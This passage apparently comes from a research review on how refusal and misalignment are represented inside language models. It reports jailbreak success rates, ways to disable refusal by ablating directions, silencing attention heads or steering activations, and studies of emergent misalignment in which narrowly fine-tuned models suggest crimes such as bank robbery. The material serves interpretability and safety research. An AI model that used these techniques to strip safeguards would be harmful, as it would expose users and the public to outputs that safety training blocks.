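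The probe may predict the outcome only because it detects that a request is blatantly harmful, so its success doesn't show that the outcome is already settled. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning chains after 20% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. The answers mostly agreed, with a measure of disagreement that would average 0.875 for coin flips staying below 0.2. However, Ri and colleagues made the model answer immediately, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let it finish reasoning. The agreement shows that the early reasoning already implies an outcome, but it doesn't rule out that later reasoning could change it.

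Two further comparisons by Ri and colleagues suggest that reasoning seldom changes whether these models refuse. Turning reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. When the text shifted between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, 71% to 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Most refusals in these models therefore seem to form by the end of the prompt or early in the chain of thought, though later reasoning matters for a minority of prompts.

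In a similar result outside safety, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026, *Therefore I am. I Think*) could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, so the early signal affects behavior.

### A late fall in the refusal signal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern, in which some models appear ready to refuse for most of the reasoning chain and then comply. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, using last-layer activations at the final token of each, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. On harmful prompts, the predicted probability of refusal rose and then leveled off at about the same level in models that often comply with harmful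 requests as in safer models. In the models that often comply, it then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the chain. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are safer, showed little or no drop.

The researchers traced the drop to attention heads, the units in each attention layer that separately bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the probe on each head's output separately and found that a few heads lowered the refusal score. Silencing about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The unmodified R1-Llama and R1-Qwen had rates of 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench.

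The head experiment is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence because it changed the models' behavior. The probe is harder to interpret. Its examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it may detect harm instead of an intention to refuse. In that case, the plateau could mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful. Chat models also do this under some jailbreaks, even when they comply. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a medical model. Signs of concern appeared while the model read 11 of 14 requests it later refused, but explicit refusal appeared that early in only five.

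Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal drops at the opposite end of the chain, at the first generated token. They measured this by projecting the activations of DeepSeek reasoning models onto refusal vectors derived from the matching ordinary chat models, averaging over all layers. Forcing the chain to open with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate from 37% to 4% in R1-Llama and from 49% to 20% in R1-Qwen.

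Interventions at both ends of the chain thus change the outcome, and the apparent moment of failure depends on the layers and vector researchers use. Late measurements are also risky because, as *Why2Speak* (2026) points out, a probe near the end of a chain may pick up information copied from text the model has already written.

None of this counts directions, because each probe reads only one and several heads can write to the same one. (The probe that Ri and colleagues used first reduces each activation to 100 components, but it too combines them into one score.)

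### How far one direction still accounts for refusal

Ablation provides better evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions for each model, one from the template tokens just before the chain of thought and one from the tokens in the chain. For both, they compared refusals with compliance on prompts from the same harmful and borderline sets, which reduces the confounding of harm with refusal. They then ablated each direction at every layer and token while the models answered 487 new prompts.

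| Model | Refused normally | After ablating the pre-chain direction | After ablating the chain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Qwen | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The table overstates how completely ablation removed refusal. A prompt counts as refused only if its score, averaged over repeated answers, is below 0.4, so a model can still refuse a prompt about half the time without it being counted. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the average score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89.

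Ablation also reduced performance more than in Arditi and colleagues' chat models, typically lowering reasoning benchmark scores by 5% to 30% in relative terms. On the 24 prompts, ablating the pre-chain direction in GPT-OSS prevented about 40% of its outputs from finishing. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that one direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models.

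They also found that the two directions usually had low cosine similarity, and suggested that several directions contribute to refusal. That may be right, but neither direction makes up for the loss of the other, because ablating either one removed most refusals. The results fit a sequence in which the state before the chain of thought influences the reasoning and the reasoning influences the answer, so a break at either stage would disable refusal.

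The written text complicates matters, because ablation cannot erase words that are already on the page. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in R1-Llama with 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal along a difference in means:

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Complied |
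|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original chain, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | New chain, written under steering | 94% |
| No | Chain written earlier under steering | 48% |

The first and last rows show a limited kind of functional redundancy. When the original text supported refusal, 61% of refusals survived the steering, and when the text supported compliance, the unsteered activations still produced refusal in 52% of cases. But this redundancy depends on the researchers' holding the text fixed. Once the model wrote its own chain under steering, the same intervention changed both the activations and the text, and only 6% of refusals survived. (The 70% is harder to interpret, since the table has no unsteered run without a chain.)

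*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares how spread out activations are in the reasoning model GPT-OSS and three chat models. It uses the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along perpendicular directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. If n directions share the variance equally, the ratio is n. At the token where the model is about to start generating, the ratio was 9.4 for GPT-OSS and 8.6, 10.2 and 14.7 for the chat models. The reasoning model's activations are therefore not unusually spread out at this position, although the ratio covers all variation there and not just variation linked to refusal.

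But GPT-OSS's decision can still change after that token. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, it refused all seven such requests. Arguments that harmful requests were harmless made it answer six of ten that it normally refused. The samples are small, and it is unclear whether the arguments acted through the refusal direction, because in roughly one random draw in five, activations moved about as far along a random direction as along the refusal direction.

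Current evidence suggests that reasoning spreads the decision to refuse over time more than it spreads the representation of refusal over directions. The evidence is strongest for R1-Llama, where one intervention overturns nearly all refusals once the model writes its own chain of thought. It is weaker for GPT-OSS, the only one of the four models with documented training in reasoning about a safety policy, because ablation disrupts so much else in that model.

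### What else differs from chat models

Reasoning models differ from chat models in training data, training objective and output length. Length alone could explain some of the extra damage from ablation, since intervening at every token creates many more opportunities for error in a long chain of reasoning than in a short answer. The contrast between R1-Llama's abrupt decisions and GPT-OSS's gradual ones is also confounded. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, but they note that the two models also differ in size.

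R1-Llama provides some evidence about the uniform-refusal explanation. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek models nearly always open with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. The refusals also vary in wording. In a check of 50 responses, Yang, Meier and colleagues found that searching for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals. A single direction can therefore have a large effect on refusal even in a model without a standard refusal opening.

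This does not rule out uniform wording as the original cause, because the direction may not come from the reasoning data. Yang, Yu and colleagues steered R1-Llama with vectors taken from its chat counterpart, which raised its attack success rate from 45% to 75% when steering one way and lowered it to 21% when steering the other. Both models descend from the same pretrained model, so they may have inherited the direction, or their separate fine-tuning may have produced similar ones. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires fine-tuning one base model on the same requests with and without a written chain of reasoning.

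## Whether other learned behaviors are as compact as refusal

Refusal may be compact because developers teach it with repetitive answers. Behaviors learned without stock refusals offer a partial test. If they also depend on one direction or a few, a compact encoding does not require repetitive refusals. Repetitive refusals could still contribute to the compactness of refusal itself, because two behaviors can be compact for different reasons.

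### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, is a useful comparison. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

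Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, whose developers had filtered refusals out of its data and then rewarded it for answering every query. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

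They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, so it cannot have learned the behavior by imitating repeated wording. Neither experiment measured how many directions encode the behavior, but together they show that it can arise without refusal training or example answers.

The evidence for a single direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). They computed it, according to Wang and colleagues, by taking the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Soligo and colleagues called the direction convergent because models trained on different datasets yielded similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

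Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter chat models on several datasets, including one of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as programming tasks with the same content.

| Model | Datasets behind the two directions | Mean cosine similarity |
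|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice; the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. So a model can have an effective direction of its own, but the training data influences where that direction points. That influence also slightly weakens the comparison with refusal. The thousands of bad answers in the training data have no stock opening,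 but they share a format and a purpose, and either might push activations the same way.

Misalignment also looks less unified than refusal. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning that caused misalignment, and selected the ten that steered misalignment most strongly. Adding any of the ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But the features produced different kinds of misbehavior. One that responds to toxic characters increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like one steered along a single feature, which suggests that the fine-tuning had changed several at once.

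Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar control in four open models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. In fine-tuned models that process images as well as text, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) finds 60% to 70% of the variance of misaligned activations in the top ten principal components. That is low for a space of thousands of dimensions but well above one. (The figure would mean more beside the same measurement for ordinary answers, which may be just as concentrated.)

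The phenomenon itself may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but differences in answer length explained much of the recovery. It also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

### Why training finds a broad solution

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in follow-up work that a model trained on bad medical advice learns to behave badly in general because that is easier to learn than giving bad medical advice alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. In their account, making a malicious character more active lowers the loss by raising the probability of the bad answers in the training data, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more likely.

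*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject, and found none that matched or improved the training loss while leaving the model better aligned on other subjects. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is harder to reach, but all the schedules used the same training objective. Training with an objective that penalized bad behavior on other subjects might reach a narrow solution easily.

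Nadaf found that in Qwen 2.5 14B, the loss curves about seven times as sharply along the weight-space directions involved in the broad solution as along a matched set of random directions. Training therefore does not favor the broad solution because the loss is flat there, which would have let the weights move along those directions with little effect on the loss.

If Wang and colleagues are right, a new behavior can be compact because training reuses something that already exists in the model. The same could be true of refusal, in which case its compactness would depend less on how refusals are worded than on what the base model already represents.

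### Character traits as directions

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) turned the search for such directions into a routine procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers questions twice, once instructed to show the trait and once instructed to suppress it. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two remaining groups.

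Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied an adapted version of the method to checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. This is a cleaner comparison than emergent misalignment because those checkpoints had not been fine-tuned at all. Repetitive fine-tuning data is evidently not necessary for a direction that steers a trait.

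Successful steering may be only weak evidence about dimension because, as with refusal, it can occur along any direction that partly overlaps with the one that controls the behavior. The earliest vectors worked even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that steering often requires a feature to have only some of the properties of a linear direction.

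Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to find out how many dimensions the characters occupy together. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that 70% of the variance required 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

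The largest component runs from fantastical characters to roles like the default assistant. The roles fell in a very similar order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. But averaging over 1,200 answers removes most of the variation within a role, so the counts describe how roles differ from one another and may miss much of what a model uses to play a single role.

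Researchers define each persona vector by contrasting two groups of answers, just as they define the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts. Traits may therefore look one-dimensional because the method contrasts only two groups. Comparing traits with refusal can't test this explanation, since both are defined this way. A test requires a property with more than two values.

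### Concepts that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might not qualify, since a model could store them as two separate numbers that vary independently. The standard example of an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which some models represent as points on a circle.

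If we number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), day 1 is at (0.62, 0.78) and day 6 is at (0.62, −0.78), so they have the same first coordinate. A tilted axis can give all seven days different values, but some days that are far apart in the week will have values that are close together.

The researchers tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the circular part of the activation to the point for another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping the entire activation. They found few other clear examples, mainly months and the years of the 20th century, and could not say whether more exist.

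Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace shapes like this circle to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the corresponding geometry in word embedding models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together.

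A model that represents months or days in a circle does not necessarily use that circle to do arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which changed the day the model read in but did not examine how the model did the addition.

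The circle of weekdays also does not seem to be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering around the circle at an early layer changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports smooth changes when steering follows a fitted curve, but Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes for weekdays only when they steered close to the output. They conclude that the model has seven separate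 states that happen to lie on a circle.

The weekday results are evidence against the idea that gradient training compresses everything into a single direction. They fit the yes-or-no explanation better, since a choice among seven values takes more space to represent than a choice between two. When Feucht and colleagues searched for subspaces that controlled the day or month, eight dimensions worked best, the most they tried for those tasks. The model may need fewer, because a larger subspace gives the search more freedom. The results show that models can use several dimensions together, but models learn weekdays from ordinary text, so they don't show that fine-tuning would ever teach a safety behavior that way.

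### Whether a behavior survives the loss of its directions

Most of the evidence on traits comes from adding directions, which cannot show whether a model has a backup mechanism for the same trait. Subtracting a direction, as Wang and colleagues did with their ten features, is also inconclusive because it can push an activation well past zero and actively suppress a behavior that would have survived simple removal. Li and colleagues' ablation is more informative. It eliminated about 71% of the misalignment in one model, but the starting rate was so low that the remaining misalignment is hard to interpret.

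Nadaf ran the addition and removal tests on the same directions. Nadaf started with Qwen 2.5 14B before any bad fine-tuning and had it read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. For each of four subjects, Nadaf took the four main directions of difference between the two readings. The four-dimensional subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008.

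Nadaf then intervened on the directions that the subjects had in common. Adding these to the original model was enough to raise its misalignment rate from zero to 45.4%, with nearly all answers still coherent. The directions also seemed necessary for learning the behavior, since keeping activations free of them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while doing the same with random directions left it at 27.5%. But when Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and removed the directions only afterward, misalignment fell by just 36%.

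The training result is confounded because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have failed to learn anything relevant. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure is also wide, from 17% to 52%.

Arditi and colleagues could disable most refusals by ablating one direction, whereas removing Nadaf's shared directions left most of the misalignment in place. But the behavior was more likely to survive Nadaf's test. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and chose the direction from the model they were testing, while Nadaf intervened at three of 48 layers and used directions from before the fine-tuning, which may have shifted them. Later layers could also have rebuilt the signal. Nadaf leaves open whether the surviving misalignment used other routes or the removal was too weak, so the result does not yet show functional redundancy.

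## Theoretical reasons to expect few directions

Showing that a compact encoding had to arise requires an argument about training itself. Researchers have based such arguments on next-token prediction, the two-way choice between refusing and complying, the lack of any reward for a backup mechanism, and the concentration of the training signal. Each argument relies on assumptions that real language models meet only partly.

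### Why next-token prediction favors linear concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why language models so often represent a concept as a direction. They modeled text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal or male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but allows both "king" and "queen". Each full combination of concept values has its own token. The language model learns a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g). Real language models use much the same formula in their last step.

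In this setting, a concept is linear if changing it alone always moves the token vector in the same direction. If gender is linear, for example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

Jiang and colleagues derive this result in two ways. One proof uses contexts that do not determine the concept, which in this example is gender. Suppose the odds of the male word against the female word are the same in all such contexts, as they would be if gender were independent of every other concept. The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is f · (g_king − g_queen), so this product has the same value in every such context. The same is true of the product for "man" and "woman". The two difference vectors must therefore be parallel, apart from any components that are orthogonal to f in all these contexts.

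The other proof relies on gradient descent and on contexts that fix the concept. If a context rules out "queen", the correct probability of "queen" is zero, which the formula can approach but never reach. Gradient descent keeps lowering the predicted probability by making the difference vector longer, and in the long run the contexts alone determine the vector's direction.

For example, suppose contexts that require the male word have the vector (1, 0) and contexts that require the female word have (0, −1). If the male token vector minus the female one is (x, y), the simplified loss in the proof is e^(−x) + e^(−y). The difference for "king" and "queen" might start at (3, 0). The loss then falls fastest as y grows, so the vector turns toward the direction (1, 1). The difference for "man" and "woman" might start at (0, 2), but it turns toward the same direction because it has the same loss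 function.

Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on simulated data with three to seven concepts that depended on one another in random ways. The token differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, they compared directions computed from contexts, such as the same sentence in French and in Spanish, with directions computed from tokens. Directions for matching concepts aligned more closely than those for unrelated concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

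If harm were one of the hidden concepts, this theory would predict a single direction for it. But the number of directions follows from the theory's assumptions, because Jiang and colleagues start with yes-or-no concepts and show that each one gets a direction. If a model treats fraud, violence and eight other harms as separate concepts, the theory predicts ten directions. Specifying a day of the week takes at least three yes-or-no variables, so a representation can be entirely linear and still need several dimensions. For concepts that depend on one another, the proof from odds gives only a low-dimensional subspace. Jiang and colleagues also note that abstract concepts need not be one-dimensional.

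The theory also covers only the last step of the network, where the final activation determines the token probabilities, while Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions in earlier layers. The proofs do not model how a network computes its final activation. They treat f as a table with a freely adjustable vector for each context. They give a reason to expect a two-valued concept to have a direction, whatever the wording of the training data, but no reason to expect refusal to depend on only one such concept.

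### Refusal as a choice between two classes

A different argument is based on the number of outcomes instead of the number of concepts. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers on seven datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the classifier, all images of the same class converged on nearly the same activation. Measured from the overall average, the class averages also approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse.

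The averages of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions. Under neural collapse, they differ along exactly C − 1, and the cosine between any two centered averages is −1/(C − 1). Three classes form a triangle in a plane, with a cosine of −1/2. Two classes have a cosine of −1, so they lie at opposite ends of a line. If a chat model sorts requests into those it refuses and those it answers, neural collapse would leave it with one direction.

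This argument depends on the loss of variation within each class, not on the number of class averages, because two points lie on a line in any network, trained or not. In the earlier example with harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (5, 3) and (3, 5), complete collapse would move both harmful prompts to their average, (4, 4). The two classes would then differ only along the diagonal. Ablating it would leave no difference between them for later layers to use, including any backup mechanism that reads from that layer.

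Language models do not meet the conditions under which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse. Their images each had one correct label, their classes had about the same number of examples, and their definition requires at least as many dimensions as classes. Text has many correct continuations, so a language model cannot reach zero error. Some tokens are far more common than others, and a vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions.

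More importantly, the labels in supervised fine-tuning are tokens, and no label marks two different answers as both being refusals. Harmful prompts therefore behave like one class at the first token only to the extent that their example answers start with the same word. Harmless prompts are not a single class, because their answers start in many ways. Treating harmful and harmless prompts as two classes thus assumes much of what the uniform-refusal explanation was meant to establish.

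It is less clear whether collapse extends to the middle layers. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) cites experiments in which variation within classes also disappeared at middle layers. However, *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) proved that in a standard simplified model, collapse throughout a deep network is not the best solution when there are more than two layers and more than two classes. The model treats the features entering the analyzed layers as free variables, and its training objective penalizes large weights, which favors solutions with even fewer dimensions than neural collapse has.

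Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. They proved that the best solutions have a bounded number of non-negligible singular values, however deep the network is. They also argued that collapse appears so often in practice because it is more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives.

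*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025), by the same team as the 2024 proof, comes closer to language models. It proves that the best solutions for deep transformers trained with a weight penalty are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as depth increases. The three proofs differ on the exact optimum, but all favor few dimensions relative to the number of classes. However, they describe the best possible solution, and a short round of safety fine-tuning of a pretrained model may end far from it.

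Chat models show signs that their activations have not collapsed into two classes. *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in certain layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. If the activations had fully collapsed into two classes, they would vary along only one direction, and harmfulness and refusal could not separate. A request that the model represents as harmful but still answers belongs to neither class.

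### No reward for a second route

We can use numbers to check Coalson and Hong's point that the training objective provides no incentive for a backup. Let x and y be the projections of an activation onto two perpendicular directions. Suppose each model's refusal score is x + y − 2 and its probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). One model gives a harmful prompt the activation (6, 0), and another gives it (3, 3).

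| Activation on a harmful prompt | Probability of refusal | Loss | Probability after ablating the x direction | Loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 98% | 0.02 | 12% | 2.13 |
| (3, 3) | 98% | 0.02 | 73% | 0.31 |

Both models have a score of 4 and therefore the same loss, so training on this loss does not favor either. They differ only when something removes a direction, which never happens in ordinary training. An objective that included the loss after ablation would favor the second model, but ablating the diagonal would still disable refusal in that model, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

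Training could suppress redundant routes, rather than merely not require them, because a model learns some routes faster than others. The training signal on the refusal score is 1 − p, where p is the current probability of refusal. In the example, this signal is 0.88 when both projections are zero and 0.02 once the first route has reached x = 6. A slower second route therefore loses about 98% of its training signal before it has formed. On this account, refusal tends to depend on whichever route the model can learn fastest, and a route that uses an existing concept of harm would be faster to learn.

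A penalty on large weights can also favor a single route, depending on how many layers the signal passes through. Suppose a signal of strength 1 must reach a total strength of 8, and each layer multiplies it by a weight. The network can use one route that produces 8, or two separate routes that produce 4 each. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and each route uses the same weight in all its layers.

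| Layers | Penalty for one route | Penalty for two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8² = 64 | 2 × 4² = 32 |
| 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × (2 × 4) = 16 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × (3 × 2.52) = 15.1 |

The penalty favors spreading the signal over two routes when there is one layer, favors neither option when there are two, and favors a single route when there are three or more. A route of strength s through L layers adds L × s^(2/L) to the penalty. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for any nonzero strength, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of routes. The preference for low rank in the work of Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli also comes from penalizing the weights of many layers.

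This calculation is less reliable for transformers. The residual stream carries a signal from one layer to the next without multiplying it by a weight, so a route does not have to add to the weight penalty at every layer. Several layers can also add to the same signal. Whether a weight penalty still favors one route depends on details the example leaves out.

### Why safety training changes the first tokens most

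Safety training also mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B with its base version using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. On harmful prompts, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later.

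Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to what the base model can already do. Even a base model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its ideal form, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε at every position after some point in the answer, for some small ε.

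The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% probability therefore provides almost no training signal, while the opening word of a refusal provides a strong one because the base model gives it a low probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the gradients from later positions stay small throughout both SFT and DPO training if the learning rate is low enough. The resulting model stays close to the base model at those positions.

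Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off much lower than the proof assumes. They argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. But at 0.5, the gradient on the correct token's score is still half its maximum. The data therefore support the claim that the gradient weakens at later positions, but not that it vanishes.

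In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own answers while keeping it close to the base model. If answers that open with "I" are always harmless and answers that open with "Sure" are always harmful, the first token determines the harm, so training adjusts that token's probabilities. The expected harm is then fixed at 0 or 1, and later tokens can't change it. Young proves that the harm gradient at each position is the covariance between the expected harm after that token and the gradient of the token's log probability. This covariance is zero beyond the point where the harm is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon.

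Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of standard objectives, not a training artifact. But Young also shows how to change that result by penalizing the model when it fails to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of returning. If the base model returns to a refusal 1% of the time, adding 4 to the log-odds raises that to 36%. Shallow alignment is therefore optimal for a particular loss, and could still be called an artifact of that loss.

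Bach and colleagues propose a third cause, that early positions receive more of the gradient because early tokens influence more predictions than late ones do. The falling KL divergence they report fits all three explanations equally well. The pattern may not be specific to safety. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the signal distinguishing preferred answers in preference data is often concentrated in the early tokens.

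The position in the text where training has the strongest effect can vary. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to assess a conversation before making a decision. It diverged from the untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision, and the divergence then faded. The change still clusters around a decision, but the training format determines where that decision falls.

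A signal that falls on one token position can point in several directions. If refusals begin with ten different words, the signal at that position pulls the final activations toward ten different output vectors. Shallow alignment therefore leads to few directions only when the openings are also alike. Labunets makes this link precise with a lemma relating repeated first words to stable rank. Young's framework does not cover activations.

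### Are safety gradients unusually low-rank?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, measured gradients directly instead of inferring their directions from token positions. They computed the gradient of the loss on refusal examples for the weight matrices of four chat models. They then decomposed each gradient into perpendicular directions and measured how much of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values) came from the largest singular values.

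| Directions kept | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Different refusal examples also produced similar gradients. The subspace for a single general refusal overlapped with the subspace for the average over the whole safety set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. In the same work, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 95.2%. Further training on a single refusal example lowered the rate to zero. The similarity between gradients helps explain why one example was enough. In other tests, an update restricted to the gradient's top 20 directions restored a model's original level of safety.

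Some of this concentration may be unavoidable. Each token in a training example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient for a given weight matrix. The gradient of a 40-token example therefore has a rank of at most 40, even if the weight matrix has thousands of rows. This limit applies to ordinary examples as well as refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe safety gradients as the most concentrated, but their table includes no ordinary tasks for comparison.

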